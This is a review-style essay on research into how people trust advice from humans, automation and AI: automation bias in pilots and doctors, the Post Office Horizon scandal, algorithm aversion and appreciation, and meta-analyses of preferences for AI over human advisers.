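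More recent research on financial advice suggests that signs of goodwill still matter. Dolan (2026), in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*, describes a study in which people were much more willing to take financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI, mainly because they felt the partner cared about them. Giving the AI a name reduced their reluctance. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment, found that involving a human adviser made AI-based advice more appealing, largely by making people feel better about it.

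These results fit the continuity view, but they also show how easily it could become impossible to refute. If the mere presence of a human counts as a sign of goodwill, any difference between human and machine advisers could be explained as a difference in signs. A testable version is that the label "AI" or "human" matters only because it changes how competent and well-meaning people expect the adviser to be.

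Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested the part about competence. In their label experiments, participants answered two-choice questions by moving a slider, which also showed how sure they were. They then saw advice beside a small icon of a person or a computer, and could move the slider again. The advice was identical under both icons, and the researchers told everyone that its source was 80% accurate. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether an AI or an average person would do better at the task.

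| Task | Source that participants expected to do better | Responses changed after "human" advice | Responses changed after "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting to an art period | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Identifying a city from a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Detecting sarcasm in an online post | Human | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guessing whether someone earns $50,000 or more | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

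On every task, people used the advice more often when it seemed to come from the source they thought better at that task. But when people did change their responses, how far they moved did not differ significantly between the labels. To explain this, the researchers proposed an "activation-integration" model, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation) and then how far to move (integration). The average influence of the advice is therefore the share of responses that change multiplied by the average movement among them. If that movement is the same under both labels, "AI" advice would have had about 14% more influence on the painting task and about 15% less on the sarcasm task.

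The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each stage. Participants whose belief in the source was one standard deviation stronger had about 28% higher odds of using the advice, which would raise a 46% chance to about 52%. The same belief had essentially no effect on how far people moved once they used the advice. After the model allowed for this belief, the label had no clear effect on either stage. This result is expected under the continuity view, since people also choose human advisers by how well suited they seem to the problem.

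The belief had less consistent effects in another experiment on paintings, in which Vodrahalli and colleagues changed the accuracy they announced. It made almost no difference among people who thought the advice was 65% accurate, and its estimated effect was negative among those who thought it was 95% accurate.

Comparing only the people who used the advice is also a problem, because the label affects who uses it. Suppose the "AI" label makes everyone move further toward the advice, but also persuades some doubters to use it, and they move only a little. The doubters would lower the average and could hide the difference. The finding that people integrate both kinds of advice alike is therefore less secure than the finding that the label affects whether they use it.

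The team also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions shown in photographs. All the advice came from an AI, but the researchers presented it to some of the doctors as a human's. The doctors changed 29.7% of their responses when the advice was presented as an AI's and 29.8% when it was presented as a human's, and their accuracy rose by about six percentage points in both groups. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a gap as large as those in the table.

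The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes found a similar split between what people prefer and what they do. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Russian for "Do you hate neural networks?"), describes their three experiments on financial decisions with more than 1,250 people. Most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a person than from an AI. They then made a provisional investment, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. Real money depended on the result. In all three experiments, participants gave the AI's advice about as much weight as the human's. In one, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but no less likely to be swayed by the AI.

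Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, had earlier summarised two experiments of the same kind with 716 people. In a poster with the same main title, Musso and Kappes report that people in the first experiment slightly preferred a human adviser, with an average of 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human). The average weight of advice was 0.43, a little above the average in studies of advice from people.

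Other comparisons are less evenly balanced. In three experiments with 1,176 people, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) found that participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a professional's. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) also found AI more influential than human advisers. In both studies, the AI's advice differed from the humans' advice, so the AI may have been more influential because its arguments were better. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that people rated chatbots as more trustworthy than human advisers, though neither changed how people donated.

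### Equal influence and equal trust

Even where a person and an AI have the same average influence, people may respond to them for different reasons. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way towards the advice, or that 40% of people adopt it outright and the rest ignore it. In a milder version of this problem, Musso found that people with strong preferences used advice from their preferred source more, so the averages may be similar partly because opposite tendencies cancel out. Musso and Kappes do not think the mechanisms are the same. They found that different factors drove people's preferences and their use of AI advice, and in their poster they describe dealing with an AI as "asymmetrical" to dealing with a person.

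Musso and Kappes think that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful. If so, their participants were mainly judging the advice itself. There would still be some continuity between trust in people and trust in AI, but the signs of competence and goodwill that ELIZA and the Stanford experiments highlighted would matter less.

A label can also have no effect because people overlook it. In a German experiment, an AI label barely changed ratings of a nutrition text, but only about 42% of those shown the label recalled any mention of a source (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). Overlooking the label is less likely to explain Musso and Kappes's results, since participants in the experiments on their poster received advice over 26 or 32 rounds.

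The weight of advice also doesn't measure some kinds of influence. Someone who rejects an AI's advice can have a weight of 0 and still become less confident in their decision. In a 440-person experiment that Salvador (2026) describes in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, people became less confident after seeing contrary advice labelled as coming from an AI, and those who rejected the advice lost more confidence than those who accepted it.

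Even if human and AI advisers influence people equally, people's trust in them may not be equally well calibrated. If people give every adviser a weight of 0.43, they are nearly right about a human who is as accurate as they are, but they badly undertrust a much more accurate AI and overtrust a much less accurate one. Musso and Kappes did not examine how good the AI's investment advice was, so their results cannot show whether anyone trusted it too much.

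### Predictions

If overtrust in AI is the same mistake as misplaced trust in people, people should notice unreliability in a machine about as well as in a person when the errors are equally visible. They should lose trust quickly after an obvious mistake, especially a confident one, and keep trusting an adviser whose mistakes stay hidden. If people expected the same accuracy from both advisers and saw the same errors, but forgave one more readily than the other, that would count against this view.

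People should also discount an AI's advice when its maker obviously stands to gain from it, just as they would a broker's. In Levine's truth-default theory, a visible motive is one trigger for suspicion. A chatbot that recommends its maker's products may give no hint of a motive, but a clever salesman also hides his. The fair test is to disclose the same interest to people advised by a machine and people advised by a person, and see whether both groups become equally wary.

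Finally, if this view is right, confiding in a chatbot should make people more open to its influence, as confiding in a person does, provided the chatbot seems equally attentive and kind. A chatbot that remembers a user's troubles and replies with sympathy should gain some of a friend's power to persuade. The prediction would be wrong if people tell a chatbot their secrets because it feels like telling no one, and are no more likely to take its advice afterwards.

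## The view that people defer to machines because they are machines

Researchers who study pilots, plant operators and other users of automation tend to explain overtrust by people's beliefs about machines. People expect a machine to be consistent and impartial and to make hardly any mistakes. Someone who expects this sees little point in checking, and accepts advice from a computer that they would have questioned from a colleague. This is a form of deference, since the person accepts the judgement because it comes from a machine.

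The continuity view is also consistent with people preferring machines, but only on tasks that machines seem good at. The deference view predicts that people will check a machine less than a person even when they know that both have the same track record. It also suggests that people will overlook the interests of a machine's maker, because the machine itself seems to have none. The deference view explains little about why people confide in machines.

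There is good evidence that people consider machines more objective and rational than humans. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, studied programs that give advice by applying rules drawn from specialists. Their 84 participants judged these programs more objective and rational than human advisers who used the same arguments. People also act on this belief. In six experiments published in 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, even when forecasting romantic attraction. But this is not necessarily overtrust, because algorithms often outperform people. To show that people trust machines too much, researchers have to look at how people respond when the machine is wrong.

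### Omission and commission errors

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine failed to report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's bad instruction without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong.

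Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, give an example from aviation. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet descending towards Cali, in Colombia, typed in part of the code for a navigation beacon near the city. The flight computer listed the matching beacons, and the crew chose the first, which was at Bogotá, far behind them. The computer began to turn the aircraft round, and the aircraft hit a mountain shortly afterwards.

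The best-known experiment on these errors is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* In it, 80 students flew a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and some gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times over eight flights.

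Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, and said that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The other students had no aid. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, gives the average results:

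| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid almost never missed the six events, while students with it missed about 40% of them. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about the design of modern cockpits.

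The students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them with far more events than it hindered. But they could have avoided their errors by checking the accurate instruments in front of them, so those errors are evidence of over-reliance, although the joystick task kept them busy.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that people expect machines to be almost perfect. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions. Students estimated these figures at only about 81% and 82%, yet still failed to check the aid. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Doubt may have made them check, or the students who checked may have discovered more of the aid's mistakes.

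### Why people stop checking

Mosier and Skitka suggested three explanations for automation bias. People may want to save effort, they may regard the machine as an authority, or they may feel that responsibility has passed to it. Only the second explanation depends on a belief about machines. People also save effort by relying on colleagues, and they often work less hard in a group because they expect others to do part of their work.

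If people regard a computer as an authority, they should prefer its advice even after seeing evidence against it. Skitka tested this by asking 200 students to imagine being a pilot, a driver or the supervisor of a nuclear power plant. The pilot's computer, for example, reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other was failing. Students learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were and chose which to follow. They showed no overall preference for the computer, and in the pilot's scenario they mostly followed the more reliable source.

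Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and dismissed them. This counts against a strong form of the deference view, in which people rank a computer's advice above other evidence. However, gauges are machines too, so the students were not choosing between a machine and a person. The students also read both indications on a page, with percentages attached, which is much easier than noticing a gauge while steering.

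Students in the scenarios also tended to follow whichever source indicated that something needed doing, whether it was the computer or the gauges, when only one of them did. This preference for action may explain some of the commission errors in the simulator, where the aid's wrong instructions always called for action.

A related idea from aviation is complacency, which the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener described in 1981 as "a low index of suspicion". In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people do several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

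Their integrated model works roughly like this:

1. A reliable, consistent system makes people more prone to complacency, and some people are more prone to it than others.
2. When they are busy, they move their attention from the automated task to something else. They may also glance at an instrument without taking in what it shows.
3. As long as nothing seems to go wrong, they learn that checking is unnecessary and do less of it.
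4. If they notice a failure, they become more careful for a while, but the less they check, the fewer failures they notice.

This model explains why the students could doubt the aid and still not check it. They only needed to be busy and to find that nothing bad usually happened when they looked elsewhere.

The model also helps to explain why experience and instruction give limited protection. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. An expert may have seen a system work correctly thousands of times. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although other indicators showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator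 had not displayed.

Radiologists show the same pattern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions also misled the most experienced, but much less often. They were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

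Some kinds of training can help. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students used the simulator alone or in pairs. Those whose training described omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display had a clear effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors. One possible reason is that seeing an instruction can remind trained people to check it, but they have no such reminder when the system gives no instruction.

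Working in pairs did not help either, even though both students had to watch for problems. Each may have relied on the aid or the other student to do the checking. The second student also had to do arithmetic, so this was not a pure test of whether two people check better than one.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it implies a single cause for errors that may have several. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software did not mark may have trusted the software too much, or may instead have concentrated so hard on the marks that little attention was left for the rest of the scan. In the second case, teaching radiologists to trust the software less would not solve the problem.

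### Following advice that is plainly wrong

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave 71 people incorrect advice from an expert system. Thirty-six of them agreed with it every time. Compared with those who disagreed at least once, they reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and remembered less about them. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system. This fits a wider theory, first developed to explain how people persuade one another, that people who do not think hard about a message rely on cues such as its source.

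*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building and away from a nearby doorway with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

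In small follow-up studies, the robot behaved even more strangely. When it pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

No human guide took part in the experiment, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* treats it as a comparison between robots and people. Participants may have assumed that an emergency robot knew about an exit they had not seen, or that the researchers would not let it lead them into danger. Many of Milgram's participants seem to have made a similar assumption about Yale. The robot experiment's participants might have followed a person in a fire warden's vest just as readily, even if that person had got lost on the way to the room.

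Doctors also follow wrong advice from chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

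The doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the wrong advice did harm only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that wrong advice from an LLM can seriously impair a trained doctor's reasoning. No group received the same errors in a colleague's note, so we can't tell from this trial whether those would have done less harm.

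### The Post Office Horizon scandal

An institution can also make deference to machines its policy. From 1999 the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters, most of whom ran their branches as small businesses, began to find shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office made them repay the money and prosecuted many of them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010.

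Many sub-postmasters had reported problems, and helpline staff told some of them that nobody else had any. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that its first version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal cleared Misra and 38 others in April 2021. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions.

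This at first looks like deference on a large scale. Although a sudden wave of dishonesty among people with good records was an unlikely explanation for so many shortfalls, investigators preferred it to a software fault. The accused usually appeared in court alone, so juries could not see that hundreds of others were telling the same story.

But misplaced trust in a machine is only part of the explanation. The Post Office had spent heavily on Horizon and had a strong interest in defending it. The Court of Appeal found that it knew of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and failed to disclose what it should have. Juries were therefore also trusting the people who assured them that Horizon worked.

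English law made those assurances harder to challenge. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption about mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, and now presume that a computer was working properly until the other side produces some evidence of a fault.

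This presumption may be sensible for a traffic light, whose failures are usually obvious, but software can work correctly for years and then fail in rare circumstances without visible signs. Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, and the Post Office held the records of known errors. The sub-postmasters had no access to them, so they could hardly produce the evidence that the law required. No similar rule presumes that a human witness is accurate, and a witness must answer questions in court.

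From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on reforming the presumption. The ministry wanted to deal with software like Horizon without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every breathalyser or text message, so it left such routine evidence out of its proposals. Separating the two is difficult because an ordinary device can also contain complicated software.

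### Whether people would check a human adviser more

The main objection to the deference view is that most studies of automation bias include no human adviser. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, the comparison group had no adviser of any kind. The results show that having an aid makes people less watchful, but a human assistant who called out events and was right 94% of the time might have had the same effect. Hofling's nurses obeyed a stranger on the telephone, so people do not always check each other.

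*The Dynamics of Trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) is one of a few studies to compare trust in machines with trust in people. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and decided when to hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to another person, but the same program controlled the pump in both cases. Faults reduced trust in either partner. One difference was that participants with a supposedly human partner also seemed to consider how trustworthy they appeared to that partner.

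This suggests that people could rely on a machine more than on a person, even if they think it no better, because they can hand it a task without looking lazy or incompetent, as they might if they gave the task to a colleague. But a machine is also easier to overrule, since it takes no offence.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues compared human and automated aids more directly, in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students had to spot a camouflaged soldier in photographs of the countryside around a US Army base. Before they had used an aid, they expected an automated one to do better than a human one. Researchers now call this expectation of near-perfect automation the "perfect automation schema", a term that also covers people's sharp loss of trust when they see the machine make a mistake.

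This expectation does not always lead to much over-reliance. In a version of the soldier task that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students saw each photograph for about three quarters of a second, then saw the aid's verdict, and then gave their own. They were wrong 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers took this as a sign of over-reliance. But anyone who pays any attention to an aid will make more errors when it is wrong, and these students still answered correctly nearly three quarters of the time when it was. When students had to give their own answer before seeing the aid's verdict, they tended to underuse the aid.

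Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann reviewed this research in *Similarities and Differences Between Human–Human and Human–Automation Trust* (2007). They accepted that people respond socially to machines, but argued that people expect other people to be fallible and to adapt, while they expect a machine to perform the same way every time. A machine's errors are therefore more surprising than a person's and damage trust more once people notice them. Their account explains how the same person can check a machine too little and later reject it too readily.

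The most relevant test in medicine gives the deference view little support. In *Do as AI Say*, Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed 265 doctors chest X-rays along with advice that was sometimes wrong. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists in the study rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while doctors with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate, whichever label it had.

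However, the doctors in that study already had the X-ray in front of them. The deference view is mainly about whether people look at the evidence at all, and final answers are a poor measure of that. A better test would repeat the flight simulator experiment with a human assistant who makes the same announcements and mistakes as the automated aid, and record how often participants look at the gauges. If they looked less often with the automated aid, the difference would be due to the machine.

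## The view that people more often trust machines too little

Psychologists who compare human judgement with statistical formulas tend to think people trust machines too little more often than too much. They think this mistake attracts less attention than automation bias because nobody investigates when good advice is ignored.

Defenders of this view believe that people often reject a better machine for a worse human. They argue that the fair comparison is between the machine and the adviser the person would otherwise have. A patient who rejects a program's diagnosis still needs a diagnosis, and will get it from a doctor who may be tired or less accurate than the program. The program's mistakes alone therefore don't show that the patient should ignore it.

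### Clinical and statistical prediction

The argument goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed 20 studies that compared clinical and statistical predictions of outcomes such as how students would perform or whether prisoners would break parole. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the information about a case, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the information in the same way every time. Meehl found that the formulas outperformed the experts.

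*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts beat formulas far less often. In mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) found that statistical methods were only "somewhat" more accurate than practitioners. The typical advantage is therefore modest, but formulas are still good advisers because they are seldom worse than experts and cost much less.

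Meehl also distinguished between gathering information and combining it, a distinction that Grove and Lloyd consider crucial in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*. His conclusion is about combining information. A psychiatrist may be far better than any formula at getting a patient to talk but worse at turning what the patient says into a prediction. This limits how far the result applies to chatbots, because a formula receives a prepared set of facts, while someone who consults a chatbot has to decide which facts to mention and may leave out an important one.

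### Algorithm aversion

Many clinicians responded to Meehl with disbelief, but decades passed before researchers ran experiments on how people react to such formulas. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best known of these. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used details such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well past applicants to a business school had done there. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants and the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

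The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the business-school task, and 90–97% larger when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing human forecasts did not significantly reduce betting on the human.

Of the participants who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that made this comparison the difference could have been due to chance. The result also held when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so people's attachment to their own judgement cannot fully explain it.

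Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" for any tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from a machine, but these participants did not start out averse. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, Dietvorst and colleagues asked how many of the 50 states the model and the participant would each rank exactly right:

| | Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | Expected by people who had seen both | Actual |
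|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

On this measure, people overrated the model even after seeing its mistakes, although they also overestimated its average error. They were right to expect less of it, but they undertrusted it relative to the other adviser, and many chose that adviser even though the model was better.

One reason may be that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This is often true, but it was irrelevant to the bet because participants received no feedback on the forecasts that counted. The effect was not always large. In the largest study, among participants who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

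### Algorithm appreciation

The opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from a machine, appears when people see no mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. Participants then saw almost perfect advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it was the average of other people's guesses. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' positions in the charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics to predict the result on attraction, and the academics expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

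The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants also either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any forecasts. People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than on another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

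People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still trust it too little. Logg and colleagues gave some participants an estimate from one randomly chosen person and others an estimate from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. On average, participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 for one other person and 314/315, or almost 1, for the average of 314 people. Participants therefore underweighted the person's estimate by 0.26 and the algorithm's by about 0.66.

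Participants did not know that the algorithm simply took an average, so some caution was reasonable. But a weight of 0.34 on its estimate would be best only if the algorithm's variance were about twice the participant's own, which is hard to believe of an estimate based on 314 people. More recently, University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) reports that people still make less use of good advice than they could.

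Experts were more prone than ordinary people to trust algorithms too little. Seventy US national-security professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts of events such as Brexit were less accurate than those of ordinary people, who had listened to it.

### Meta-analyses

Researchers have tried to settle the question by combining many experiments. They usually express each result as Cohen's d, which here is the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative number means people preferred humans, and a difference of 0.2 in either direction is conventionally considered small.

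In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies. These contained more than 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 contexts, such as cancer diagnosis, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). The researchers argue that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and think the task does not require attention to them as individuals. When the researchers split the contexts at the median on both dimensions, only one of the four groups showed a preference for AI:

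| | Less need for personal attention | More need for personal attention |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Preferring an adviser that seems more capable is sensible, so the first condition is not a sign of undertrust, but the second might be. People resist AI in medicine, therapy and job interviews partly because they think it applies the same rules to everyone. That was a fair description of many older systems, and the studies in this meta-analysis end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot can at least ask about someone's circumstances and respond to the answers.

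*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (effect size d = −0.21). The average was −0.42 for research from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for research since 2020. People preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but were indifferent between AI and humans without expertise (0.01).

Only 67 of the 440 results measured what people did, while the rest recorded feelings, opinions or intentions. Results averaged −0.14 for behaviour and −0.23 for everything else, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but this is far from certain because the few results from field settings averaged −0.25.

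A third meta-analysis seems to find the reverse. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated human and AI advice equally when they only judged the content. The preference was weaker when the decision seemed remote or mattered less to them. This does not necessarily contradict the weaker aversion in behavioural studies, because someone can imagine choosing a health plan for themselves without actually choosing one.

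The meta-analyses differ partly because they cover different years, tasks and human alternatives, and count different things as a preference. None of their averages measures undertrust directly, because preferring a human is a mistake only if the AI is better. For 275 of its 440 results, *Not all AI is created equal* has no information on how well the AI performed. In the 35 results where the AI outperformed the human, the average was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from no preference. Well-calibrated people who knew of the AI's advantage would have clearly preferred it. This is probably the meta-analyses' best evidence for undertrust, but it comes from a small part of the data.

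### Labels and real advice in finance and health

Two recent sets of finance experiments, both with real money at stake, seem to contradict each other. In Merkle's experiments, people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a professional's and were more satisfied with them. But in four experiments with 3,600 Americans, Stradi and Verdickt's *Man vs. Machine* (2024) found that people changed their expectations of the stock market less when an analyst's forecast involved AI, because they found it less credible. People believed forecasts from human analysts most, then those from a human and an AI together, and those from an AI alone least, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024).

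What participants could see largely explains the contradiction. Stradi and Verdickt's participants saw little more than a number and its source. Klement's *Do you trust AI forecasts* quotes one version, in which an "advanced AI model" predicts modest economic growth and a 5% return over the next year. Nobody can judge such a forecast by reading it, so people had to go by the source. Merkle's participants could assess the recommendations they received, and ChatGPT's may well have been better or more convincing.

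Merkle's other results support this explanation. When participants could choose an adviser before seeing any recommendations, most chose the professional, so they apparently did not expect to like the AI's advice as much as people did once they saw it. The AI's advantage also shrank when participants could watch how their investments were doing. Merkle thinks this distracted them from the quality of the advice. Dietvorst's participants behaved similarly, since whether an investment makes money is an unreliable sign of whether the recommendation was sound.

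Experience with a machine does not always make people trust it less. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), 56% of participants initially adopted a human adviser's recommendations and 57.7% adopted an algorithm's. By the seventh day of the experiment, the adoption rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the algorithm. The participants came from an online platform and may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

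*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Asheley Landrum and colleagues in which 1,502 American adults read advice on health questions, such as whether to seek emergency care for chest discomfort. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the advice an average credibility of 3.53 when it was labelled as coming from a human nurse, 3.13 when it was labelled as coming from a specialised "AI nurse" and 3.21 when it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT.

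People rated accurate but surprising advice 3.12 on average, compared with 3.46 for advice that matched common expectations, and the gap was wider when the medical risk was higher. They therefore doubted sound advice partly because it was unfamiliar, whoever gave it. This matters more for an adviser that knows more than its users, because its most useful advice will often surprise them.

### Turning to AI out of distrust of people

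Some people may trust AI because they distrust the human alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 students in Colombia to imagine 30 situations and choose whom to consult in each: an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI 28%. They mostly chose the AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones. Those who had reported less trust in peers, adults and priests were more likely to choose the AI.

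The evidence linking distrust of people to choosing AI is weak. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas tested how well students' trust and background predicted their choices in three situations where AI was popular. On a standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.63. They emphasise a different score of almost 0.9, but that score is naturally high when most people make the same choice. The study was also correlational, so it can't show that distrust caused the choices.

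Landrum's experiment found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. People who were sceptical of the medical profession considered the AI nurse as competent as the human nurse, while others considered it much less competent. This result was exploratory, and Landrum is testing whether it holds up. Women in Stradi and Verdickt's experiments responded more to AI forecasts than men did, and Money Management's *Do consumers trust AI-generated advice?* quotes the researchers' suggestion that women may regard AI as free of gender bias.

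Distrust of people is a good reason to turn to AI if it is based on evidence about the advisers available and the AI does not have the same fault. A woman whose bank has repeatedly steered her towards overly cautious investments has grounds to seek advice elsewhere. But she also needs to know whether chatbots treat women differently, and some do. MIT Sloan describes research by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues in which the financial advice of LLMs varied with gender and with how people worded their questions.

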